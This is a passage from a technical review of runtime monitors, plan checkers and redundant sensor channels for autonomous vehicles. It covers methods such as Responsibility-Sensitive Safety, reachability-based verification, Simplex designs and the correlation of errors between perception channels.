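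The number of faults that the system can identify with certainty depends on the quality of the tests. It is 5 if a test always fails when anything it checks is wrong, 3 if a test may miss faults only when everything it checks is wrong, and 0 if a test may pass whenever something is wrong. Antonante and colleagues call the last kind the easiest to implement. Their own test for missing objects only compares the number of objects on each list, so it passes if the camera misses a pedestrian but reports a cyclist who isn't there.

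In another scenario, which was not in the training data, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and the first alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. In ten runs at different times of day and in different weather, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave an average warning of 7.54 seconds. But for a few metres the deer was outside the radar's field of view, and neither the camera nor the lidar detected it, so all the tests passed and the alarm stopped although the deer was still there. A continuity check could have kept the alarm active.

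Many inconsistencies are harmless, such as an error in the position of a car on the other side of a divided highway. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) therefore generates plausible alternatives to the perceived scene and estimates how much riskier the vehicle's planned path would be in them. This method detected risky failures better than the baselines did, but it was slow because it had to predict how other road users would move.

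### Diagnosis with other evidence

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri et al., 2025) describes a way to diagnose faults without redundant sensors. If a robot's camera finds very few recognisable points in an image, the camera could be damaged or it could be facing a blank surface. The method predicts what the robot would measure after different movements under each explanation, then chooses a movement that helps to distinguish between them. Han and colleagues demonstrate this with a space robot that changes its orientation. The method assumes that only one fault is present at a time, and a shuttle in traffic has much less freedom to turn for a test.

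Developers have more time after an incident. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to analyse recordings of failed Apollo drives. The agents first look for the responsible module, then compare the documented purpose of its code with what the code does. For 77.8% of real bugs, the faulty code was among the top five suspects. This approach could plausibly find the routine with only 64 rows. No faulty line of code caused the missed padded coat, so the approach could not find one there.

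### Rules for unreliable conditions

A monitor can also learn from past errors which conditions make perception unreliable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* describes a monitor that does this with fuzzy rules. It uses eight properties of each image, including weather, type of road, time of day, brightness and contrast. During training, it groups similar conditions around a typical example, called a prototype. Each group has a rule that predicts whether the detector will miss something. The rules are fuzzy because an image can belong to a group partly, depending on its distance d from the prototype and the spread σ of the group:

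membership = 1 / (1 + d²/σ²)

An image at a distance of σ has a membership of 0.5. The monitor learns from one image at a time, so developers can update it after they retrain the detector.

The researchers trained it on 6,127 images from BDD100K and obtained ten groups. The rules marked two groups as unreliable, one of them very dark city streets on clear nights. The researchers excluded both from the operational design domain, which left 87% of the 2,626 validation images. They then compared the monitor with others, first for all missed objects and then only for hazardous misses, meaning a stopped car ahead that the detector overlooked:

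| Monitor | Safety gain, all misses | Availability cost, all misses | Safety gain, hazardous misses | Availability cost, hazardous misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Random alarms | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |

The results support the paper's claim that the fuzzy monitor does not compromise availability, but not its claim that the monitor can improve safety. The monitor detected about 4% of all misses and none of the hazardous ones, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been just as safe. However, there were only about 11 hazardous misses, which is too few for a reliable ranking.

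The rules may be more useful during development, because people can read them and turn them into limits on where the vehicle may drive. The researchers also used the groups to estimate a rate of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ hazardous misses per frame, or about 18 an hour at ten frames a second. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it treats every missed frame as a crash, although a crash in their scenario would take 14 misses in a row.

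### Shared blind spots in a safety argument

Comparing sensors simplifies one part of a safety argument because developers don't have to list every reason a camera's detector might miss a pedestrian, which would be impossible. A working lidar can reveal the miss whether a padded coat, low sun or a flipped bit caused it. Disagreements between sensors also give developers examples of errors without the need to label every recording.

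Errors that the sensors share cause no disagreement, so a log of disagreements leads to an overestimate of error coverage. If the camera's detector misses 1,000 pedestrians and the lidar's detector finds 900 of them, the log contains only those 900 misses, and the estimated coverage is 100% instead of 90%.

Detectors that use different sensors can still make the same errors. Antonante and colleagues note that two classifiers trained on similar data may give the same wrong label, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the error. A third detector helps only if it finds some of the pedestrians that the other two miss.

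To estimate how many errors the sensors share, developers would have to check recordings in which all the sensors agreed. If the sensors all missed the same 100 pedestrians in every million, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 randomly chosen encounters with pedestrians for a 95% chance of finding at least one such miss.

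## Checking the plans of a learned planner

A detector that misses a pedestrian has made an error, but a planner often has several acceptable options. If a delivery van blocks half the lane, waiting behind it and passing it slowly may both be acceptable. A plan that differs from what a good driver would do is therefore weak evidence of an error. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared human drivers with VAD, a network that plans a path directly from camera images. Three seconds ahead, VAD's planned position was more than a metre ahead of or behind the human's in 79.2% of frames, and more than a metre to the side in 31.5%. Many of these differences are probably harmless choices of speed.

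The harm from a bad plan also comes later and depends on what other people do. Suppose the planner has the shuttle pass the van at full speed with half a metre to spare. If nobody steps out from behind the van, the shuttle arrives on time and its log contains no sign of a problem.

A checker can still test some properties of a plan before the shuttle moves. The plan must be drivable. At 30 km/h, for example, a curve with a 10-metre radius causes a sideways acceleration of 6.9 m/s², which would throw standing passengers off their feet. The plan must also obey rules that engineers can write down, such as speed limits and stop lines, and leave the shuttle room to stop. Room to stop is the hardest of these to define because it depends on what other road users do.

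### A safe following distance

No plan is safe against everything that other road users might do. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) gives the example of dense traffic in which every driver wants to hit the automated vehicle. The vehicle would then probably have a collision every few seconds.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed such an assumption for the company Mobileye. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), requires the vehicle to allow for reasonable mistakes by others. It is meant to keep the vehicle from ever causing a crash, although the vehicle may still be in one.

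When one vehicle follows another, the worst reasonable case is that the front one brakes hard while the rear one is still accelerating. With v_r and v_f for the speeds of the rear and front vehicles and ρ for the response time, the minimum safe distance is:

d_min = v_r × ρ + ½ × a_accel × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a_accel)² / (2 × a_min) − v_f² / (2 × a_max)

Here a_accel is the rear vehicle's greatest acceleration during the response time, a_min is the braking it can be relied on to achieve afterwards, and a_max is the hardest braking assumed for the front vehicle. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

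Suppose the shuttle follows a car and both travel at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s). The shuttle responds within 0.5 seconds, accelerates by at most 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4 m/s². The car brakes at up to 8 m/s²:

d_min = 4.17 + 0.25 + 10.89 − 4.34 = 10.97 m

If the gap falls below 11 metres, the shuttle has half a second before it must brake at 4 m/s² or more, and it must keep braking until the gap is safe again. This provably prevents a rear-end collision, because a collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and braking that starts within half a second of that moment is enough. The shuttle can do the calculation separately for each nearby vehicle and obey the strictest limit. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that the required braking can be harsh, which makes the ride less comfortable and uses more fuel.

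The proof depends on the chosen values. If the car ahead hits a lorry and stops dead, the shuttle will hit the car because it needs 15.3 metres to stop. Allowing for instant stops would mean treating every car ahead as stationary, and at 100 km/h the required gap would grow from 69 to 118 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, since they determine what a driver may assume about others. The model also has rules for cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and crashes that the vehicle could avoid even if someone else is at fault.

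### Enclosing every permitted movement

*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, describes software that checks plans geometrically. For each road user, the software calculates the reachable set, which contains every position and speed the road user could have at a given time, allowing for measurement errors and assuming a maximum acceleration. Adding the road user's dimensions gives the area the road user might occupy.

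The maximum acceleration for pedestrians is 0.6 m/s². In t seconds, someone standing at the kerb could therefore move up to ½ × 0.6 × t² metres in any direction, which is 0.3 metres after one second, 1.2 metres after two and 30 metres after ten. Checking a long plan this way would treat the whole road as blocked.

The software therefore checks only the first part of the plan, followed by a fail-safe trajectory that ends in a safe state. It also calculates the area the vehicle itself might occupy, allowing for steering errors and other disturbances. If this area never overlaps with the area any other road user might occupy, the vehicle carries out the first part of the plan while the software looks for a new fail-safe trajectory. If the software finds none, the vehicle follows the previous one, which is still safe because the earlier check covered every permitted movement.

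The software keeps the areas small by initially assuming that road users follow traffic rules, for example that nobody enters a lane meant for the opposite direction. If a road user breaks a rule, the software drops that assumption for that road user. In one simulation, a pedestrian crossed on a red light 20 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h, and the fail-safe trajectory avoided her. The calculation took 14 milliseconds.

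When a vehicle's plans are checked online, its safety depends little on the quality of the planner. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), the vehicle executed only safe trajectories in recorded urban scenes, even with a planner that was unaware of other traffic. TUM (2020), where the work was done, reported that the check did not impair driving performance in simulations. Althoff and Dolan (2014) had demonstrated an earlier version in test drives with a real vehicle in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*. *SanDRA* (2025) applied reachable sets to the decisions of a language model.

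However, the guarantee covers only movements within the assumed limits. A person who goes from standing to walking at 1.4 m/s in one second accelerates at 1.4 m/s², more than twice the pedestrian limit. The shuttle needs 2.1 seconds to stop from 30 km/h. In that time, a pedestrian could move 1.3 metres under the original limit but 3 metres at 1.4 m/s². If the limit were raised to 1.4 m/s², the shuttle would have to slow down for many people who are just standing on the pavement.

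Gentle braking has a similar drawback. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a more comfortable fail-safe trajectory takes longer, so the check must look further ahead and the vehicle may become too cautious. The paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise, the same deceleration as the shuttle's.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex design pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. In the shuttle, the learned planner would be the capable controller, and the simple one could be a program that only brakes. In every cycle, a checker predicts where the next step of the learned plan would take the shuttle. If the simple controller could still stop the shuttle safely from there, the shuttle takes the step. Otherwise the simple controller takes over immediately. As long as the shuttle starts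 in a state from which it can stop safely, every step leads to another such state.

Checking the plans also helps with ISO 26262. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses an autonomous race car as an example, in which a supervisor developed to ASIL D monitors a planner that has no ASIL rating. Developers could then retrain the planner without repeating the safety proof, although the proof covers only the hazards that the supervisor checks.

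*Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a related design on three driving networks, including VAD. Its monitor predicts the movements of the vehicle and nearby road users over the next three seconds. If enough recent plans lead to a predicted collision or a missed stop signal, a conventional program takes over, steers around obstacles and adjusts the vehicle's speed to the traffic ahead. The network regains control after producing a series of safe plans.

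In simulation, this prevented 64.38% of violations, such as collisions. That figure resembles an error coverage for the planner, but the monitor received perfect information about its surroundings on one of the two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues also report an F3 score of 0.899 for the takeover decisions, which gives far more weight to catching hazards than to avoiding false alarms. A monitor that caught every hazard could reach 0.899 even if only 47% of its takeovers were necessary.

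### Letting the checker use learned outputs

A simple checker often stops the vehicle unnecessarily because it has so little information about the scene. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) presents a possible solution. It builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which the checker has its own conventional lidar detector. This detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, and that guarantee limits how fast the vehicle can safely drive. If the learned detector misses such an obstacle, the checker stops the vehicle. But the checker cannot determine which lane the obstacle is in, so it may also brake for a car parked beside the road.

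Synergistic Simplex gives the checker the lane boundaries found by the learned component. The checker then brakes for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane, releases the throttle without braking for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest.

Safety standards normally forbid a checker to use unverified information. Bansal and colleagues prove that the checker's original guarantee still holds if the unverified output it uses is independent of the function being checked, meaning that neither feeds into the other. Lane detection meets this condition because it does not use the list of obstacles, and the obstacle detector does not use the lanes. The checker must not use anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, such as a shared step that prepares the images, because one fault could then cause errors in both the detector and the checker. Bansal and colleagues leave outputs that depend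 on the obstacle detector for future work.

The guarantee covers only failures of obstacle detection. If lane detection fails too, Synergistic Simplex can be more dangerous than Perception Simplex. Suppose the lane fault has a 50% chance of causing a dangerous action, the missed obstacle has an 80% chance unless the checker intervenes, and the lane fault misleads the checker half the time. The probability of a dangerous action is then 90% without a checker, 50% with Perception Simplex and 70% with Synergistic Simplex.

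Bansal and colleagues tested the designs in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination. They made the learned component overlook a stationary obstacle, either in the vehicle's lane or close to it in the next one:

| Design | Runs with a collision, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driving alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
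| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In a separate simulator, the checker could also send the obstacle's position to the planner and let it plan again. With this feedback, the vehicle completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane.

The gain in completed routes is large, but the tests had no other traffic, and the proof assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane boundaries. The definition of independence is also fairly weak. In the tests, one network detected both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output feeds into the other, but glare could make both wrong, and the guarantee does not cover that case.

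### When the pedestrian is missing from the list

RSS needs the distance to other road users, and Pek and colleagues' software takes the detected obstacles as input. If a pedestrian is missing from these data, a plan to drive into that pedestrian passes both checks. Argus has the same weakness when it relies on a perception network.

Suppose the shuttle's planner produces 1,000 hazardous plans. In 600 of them, it misjudges a person who is on the list, and in the other 400, the person is missing from the list. Even with perfect rules, a plan checker that uses the same list can detect only the first 600, which is an error coverage of 60%.

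Perception Simplex reduces the problem by giving its checker a separate detector, though separate channels can still make the same errors. Its detection guarantee also depends on an obstacle's height. A person lying in the road may be too low for guaranteed detection until the shuttle is close, so the shuttle would have to drive slowly enough to stop within that distance.

### End-to-end models

An end-to-end model is a single trained system that turns sensor data into a trajectory. It may not produce a list of objects, and without one, a checker has no distance to put into the RSS formula.

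Developers can train the model to output the objects it detects as well as a plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned numerical representations but also output objects and road features, partly so that software can validate the driving decisions. A checker could then catch a plan that would hit a pedestrian on the model's list of objects. If the model misses the pedestrian, both the list and the plan will probably be wrong.

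Another option is to run a separate perception system for the checker. This takes more computing power, but the checker no longer depends on the information available from the end-to-end model.

End-to-end models also limit the response to a failed check. If a model cannot accept a correction such as "obstacle ahead, plan again", the checker can only override its plan. The model in Bansal and colleagues' main experiment had this limitation, so they tested replanning in a different simulator.

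### Plan checkers in service

Several companies describe a plan checker in vehicles they operate or supply. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the company's checker an independent onboard validation layer. The layer is itself based on AI and checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. It is unclear how independent the layer is, because the 2025 post describes one underlying model that generates both the trajectories and signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, it may share some of the planner's errors.

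NVIDIA uses an end-to-end model for the core driving in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, with a "classical safety stack" running in parallel. According to NVIDIA's product description, this stack has its own safety-certified perception and planning. Einride, which builds electric transport vehicles without a cabin, combines learned driving with a deterministic safety checker, according to Auto Connected Car News' *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026).

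Mobileye divides the task differently, using separate models for sensing, planning and acting, according to its *Compound AI*. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* lists RSS as the company's method for dealing with planning errors. Mobileye announced on its *AV Safety* page in May 2026 that the testing company TÜV SÜD had certified its safety approach for vehicles that drive themselves without a human fallback. That certification covers the approach and does not measure how many bad plans RSS stops.

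Waymo's two posts give no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the validation layer. The 2025 post reports that, over more than 100 million driverless miles, Waymo's vehicles had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is strong evidence about the safety of the whole vehicle, but it provides little information about the validation layer. The planner could be that safe by itself, or it could be as dangerous as a human driver, with the validation layer preventing more than 90% of its serious-injury crashes.

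Waymo had already described its validation layer when it recalled vehicles over their handling of standing water. If the recalled vehicles used that layer, it did not reliably stop plans to drive into flooded roads.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software warns that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. The warning is plausible, but Waymo has a commercial interest in making it, and its case would be stronger if it published what share of errors its own checker catches.

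### Predicting a planner's failures

A monitor can also learn to recognise when a planner is about to fail. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, built one that reads the internal representations of an end-to-end model without changing how it drives. These consist of many sets of numbers, called tokens, which represent nearby road users, the vehicle itself and the road. The monitor gives each token a risk score ℓ and combines the N scores:

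combined score = ln[(1/N) × Σ exp(ℓ)]

If one of 50 tokens scores 6 and the rest score 0, the ordinary average is 0.12 but the combined score is 2.2. A single dangerous pedestrian therefore still raises the score clearly in a busy scene.

Liang and colleagues trained the monitor on simulated drives that ended in collisions or other violations, then tested it on 44 new routes. They chose thresholds at which it raised an alarm in at most 5% of the frames that did not precede a violation:

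| Driving model | Violations with a warning | Average warning, counting misses as zero |
|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
| VAD | 71.3% | 1.23 s |

When the monitor caught a violation, it gave an average of 1.4 to 1.7 seconds' warning. The shuttle needs about one second to avoid a stationary obstacle at 30 km/h, so many of these warnings would be early enough. At 60 km/h it would need 2.1 seconds, but the monitor was trained to predict only two seconds ahead. False alarms are a bigger problem, because at 20 frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means an average of one false alarm per second.

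The thresholds in the table also came from the test routes, which favours the monitor. With thresholds from separate validation routes, the monitor caught 43.7% of DriveTransformer's violations. A simpler method that detects sudden changes in the planned path and controls caught 60.1%, with slightly fewer false alarms. The new monitor still performed better on UniAD and VAD.

Advani and colleagues question whether a monitor needs access to the model's internal values. They trained one monitor on 512 internal values from VAD and another on 24 values available from outside, which describe the vehicle's motion, the driving command and the planned path. Each monitor had to predict when the planned path would differ from the human driver's by more than two metres on average. The internal values gave an AUROC of 0.868 and the external ones 0.924. Combining them gave 0.917, so adding the internal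 values brought no measurable improvement.

Both monitors were much worse at predicting danger, each with an AUROC of about 0.70 for predicting whether the plan would pass within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian. A monitor can therefore be good at predicting unusual plans but poor at predicting hazardous ones. These tests used recorded traffic, which could not react to the plan, so they do not directly contradict the results from Liang and colleagues' simulator.

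Some driving models output a written description of their reasoning along with a planned trajectory. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) presents a monitor that checks whether the trajectory matches the manoeuvre in the description. This could catch a mismatch, such as a trajectory that accelerates when the described manoeuvre is a stop, but not an error present in both, such as failing to account for a pedestrian.

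*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability that the system will violate a safety rule within a set number of steps. Its model learns from simulation a range, rather than a single value, for the probability that one situation leads to another. If the chance that a pedestrian steps into the road is between 10% and 30%, the monitor uses whichever value in that range gives the highest risk. Its risk estimate is therefore never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same observations, provided that the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges.

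## Redundant channels and failures they share

A monitor that predicts a network's errors must first learn what those errors look like. Engineers avoid this requirement with redundancy, building a second channel that does the same job and comparing the results. Consistency checks inside a perception system also compare outputs, but a full second channel can keep driving the vehicle when the first fails.

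### Comparing and voting

A disagreement between two channels does not show which one is wrong, so the system needs a reaction that is safe either way. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two processors ran different programs to control the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected itself, and the aircraft could still land safely. Around Gothenburg, railway signals turned red when two control programs disagreed.

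Three channels allow a majority vote, but the right voting rule depends on which error is worse. In this example, each channel misses 1,000 in a million pedestrians and raises false alarms in 1,000 of a million empty scenes, and all errors are independent:

| Rule | Missed per million pedestrians | False alarms per million empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two channels, brake if either reports a pedestrian | 1 | 1,999 |
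| Three channels, brake if at least two do | 3 | 3 |
| Three channels, brake if any does | 0.001 | 2,997 |

The majority vote greatly reduces both kinds of error, but it also overrules a channel when only that channel detects a pedestrian. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes an architecture that checks one channel's planned path against another channel's view of the scene. In its tests, adding a third channel improved availability, even though that channel had limited abilities.

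### ASIL decomposition

ISO 26262 gives developers a practical reason to use redundancy. Under ASIL decomposition, they can assign a safety requirement to two elements that each fulfil it alone, and develop them to lower grades. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or one ASIL C and one ASIL A. The development process becomes less strict, but the hardware targets for the safety goal stay the same. Two ASIL B channels that together protect pedestrians must still keep their combined PMHF below 10 FIT.

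The two elements must be independent enough that a failure in one does not cause a failure in the other and no single cause can disable both. Developers look for shared power supplies, clocks, software libraries and similar weaknesses. Running the same program on two processors generally does not make them independent enough.

Independence is hard to define for two trained networks. Two teams could train different networks on different computers, but if both teams collected their images between May and September, both networks might miss a pedestrian in a padded winter coat. The networks could also share a public data set, labelling rules or pretrained weights. ISO 26262 sets no numerical limit for "sufficiently independent". The most direct evidence of independence is how often the networks are wrong at the same time.

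### The effect of a small correlation

Suppose two channels each miss a pedestrian with probability p, and r is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and 1 means that they always coincide. The probability that both channels miss the same pedestrian is:

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two channels each miss a fault with probability p = 0.001 and their misses are independent, the probability that both miss it is one in a million. If the correlation between their misses is r = 0.1, that probability is 0.000101, about 100 times as high. When p is much smaller than r, the joint probability is roughly r × p. Reducing p tenfold in both channels while r stays the same would then reduce joint misses only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold reduction if the channels were independent.

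The same formula gives the error coverage of a second channel that serves as a monitor. It detects a pedestrian whom the first channel has missed with this probability:

error coverage = (1 − p) × (1 − r)

When the correlation r between the two channels is 0.1, error coverage is about 90%. To reach 99%, r must be below 0.01, however good each channel is individually.

For hardware, IEC 61508 accounts for this problem with a common-cause factor, β, which is the share of a channel's failures that also affect the other channel. Joint failures occur at roughly β times the failure rate of one channel, so β plays the same role as r. Engineers estimate β with a checklist that covers separate cabling, different designs and staff training, among other things. The result is usually between 0.5% and 10%. The checklist has no items for training data, so it is little help in estimating β for two networks.

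Failures can be correlated even if the channels have nothing in common, because the same encounters can be difficult for both. Suppose 1% of encounters are difficult, for example because fog hides most of the person. Each channel misses 10% of the pedestrians in those encounters and nobody else, and within the difficult encounters the misses are independent. Each channel then misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall, and one in 10,000 is missed by both. The correlation is again about 0.1.

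### Programs written separately

Knight and Leveson's experiment is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from a single specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

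Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of the tests. Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two of those tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from California failed in all the same tests. If failures were independent, fewer than one joint failure would be expected for that pair.

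The shared failures occurred without shared code. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there.

The experiment covered one problem, and the programs had at most 1,004 lines. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that diverse programs may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence would predict, not that they are useless.

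### Several networks on one sensor

Networks that learn from examples have an additional way to share mistakes. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters or small colour photographs. They varied the training data, the architecture and the weight initialisation method, then measured the correlation between the networks' errors.

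With the same training data, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs. Separate training data reduced it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. For letters, these figures mean that the second network was right on about 26% of the inputs the first one got wrong if they shared training data, and on 38% if they did not.

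Penalizing shared errors during training could push the correlation for letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. A mild penalty worked better, raising the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point with a correlation of around 0.5. These networks were tiny and made far more errors than a vehicle could tolerate, so the exact correlations may not apply to a pedestrian detector. The tests are still good evidence that giving two networks different architectures does not make their errors independent.

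*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) likewise found correlated errors among image classifiers. Much larger models also make correlated errors, at least with text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, whereas the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but correct models were often outvoted.

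*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) argues against duplicating learned modules because it takes much more computing power and leaves the inherent problems of learning unsolved. It proposes a lighter second channel made up of sensor and plausibility checks.

### Separate sensors

Using different sensors should make errors less similar. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated this by giving five networks images of three-dimensional digits from different angles. The average correlation between the networks' errors was about 0.25, much lower than for networks that received the same image. But all five networks received the same kind of data, whereas a camera and a lidar work on different physical principles.

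Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, compared a camera-based and a lidar-based detector on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes. Their counts make it possible to calculate how often both detectors would miss an object if their misses were independent, and how many of the camera's misses the lidar catches:

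| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | Share of camera misses that lidar catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 72% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 54% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 43% |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 24% |
| Pedestrians, all distances | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 36% |

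The correlation is 0.16 within 10 metres and 0.51 beyond 50 metres. Distance probably explains part of this, since a distant pedestrian covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses. An object behind a parked van is also hard for both sensors to detect.

The miss rates are high partly because they include objects that are far away or mostly hidden, and because a detection counts as a miss if its position is too inaccurate. The shuttle needs less than 15 metres to react and stop from 30 km/h, so the first two rows matter most. Even within 10 metres, the lidar also misses more than a quarter of the objects the camera misses. Many of these shared misses may last only a frame or two, in which case they would not be hazardous.

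Weather can affect a lidar and a camera at once. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) shows a recording in which a lidar fails to detect a black car in the rain because the car reflects too little light. The same rain could leave drops on a camera lens.

### Learned beside conventional

A conventional algorithm is not trained on data, so it cannot share the gaps in a network's training data. For example, a lidar routine that reports anything solid above the road would respond to the woman in the padded coat without recognising her as a person. Aslam and colleagues combine a network and a conventional algorithm in their graded scheme.

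The conventional channel may not distinguish a pedestrian from a bush, so it tends to raise more false alarms. Fog and parked vans affect both channels, and the conventional channel's programmers may have overlooked the same unusual cases as the people who chose the network's training pictures. Combining the two channels removes one important shared cause of failure, which is a good reason to prefer this design to a second network on the same camera, but it does not guarantee that the channels fail independently.

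### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye builds its driverless system from a camera channel and a channel that combines radar and lidar. Each channel produces a complete model of the surroundings, and the company has built development vehicles that drive with only one of them. In describing its safety methodology, Mobileye argues that separating the sensors increases independence, so the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities.

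Multiplying the channels' failure rates would greatly reduce the testing needed. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that each channel needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, whereas a system that fuses the sensors early would need hundreds of millions. *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*, also from Mobileye, gives a lower figure for the alternative, in the millions of hours.

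If each of two channels fails once in 10,000 hours, about 30,000 hours without a failure are enough to demonstrate this with 95% confidence. If the failures are independent and each hour counts as one trial, both channels fail together once in 100 million hours, which would take about 300 million hours to demonstrate directly. But with a correlation of only 0.01 between their failures, the channels would fail together about once in a million hours, and with a correlation of 0.1, about once in 100,000 hours.

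Testing each channel separately does not reveal the correlation. Gottschalk and colleagues worked out how much data it would take to measure it. For the shuttle, suppose the two channels together may miss at most one pedestrian in a million. With 95% confidence, the approximate numbers of encounters are:

| What the developers test | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| Both channels together | 3 million |
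| Each channel, if misses are known to be independent | 3,700 |
| Each channel, if the correlation is known to be 0.1 | 370,000 |
| Whether the correlation is low enough to justify the second row | 2.7 million |

Proving independence therefore takes almost as much data as testing the whole system. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that redundancy would reduce the necessary test data by at most a factor of ten with the lowest correlations they observed. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly argue that, for conventional programs, experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates.

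Mobileye's separation of the sensors is still sensible. A channel that can drive by itself lets the vehicle continue if the other fails, and different sensors probably share fewer errors than two networks on one camera. The multiplication is the weak point, because neither of Mobileye's two descriptions gives a measured correlation, and the public detectors that Cao and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.16 even at close range.

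That comparison is limited because Mobileye counts only perception errors that inevitably lead to a crash. The correlation between these errors could be lower, since many ordinary misses involve distant or hidden objects that pose no danger. It could also be higher if the few remaining errors occur mostly in scenes that are difficult for every sensor.

### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

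A train can be a simpler case than a car, because its track is fixed and it can usually brake to a stop without being hit from behind. But it cannot steer around an obstacle, and its stopping distance is long. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates how often a driverless freight train travelling at up to 120 km/h would fail to report an obstacle. The paper's limit is one such failure in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), which corresponds to SIL 3.

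Their basic module has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. Based on published results, the researchers assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, the module misses 0.16% of obstacles (0.04²).

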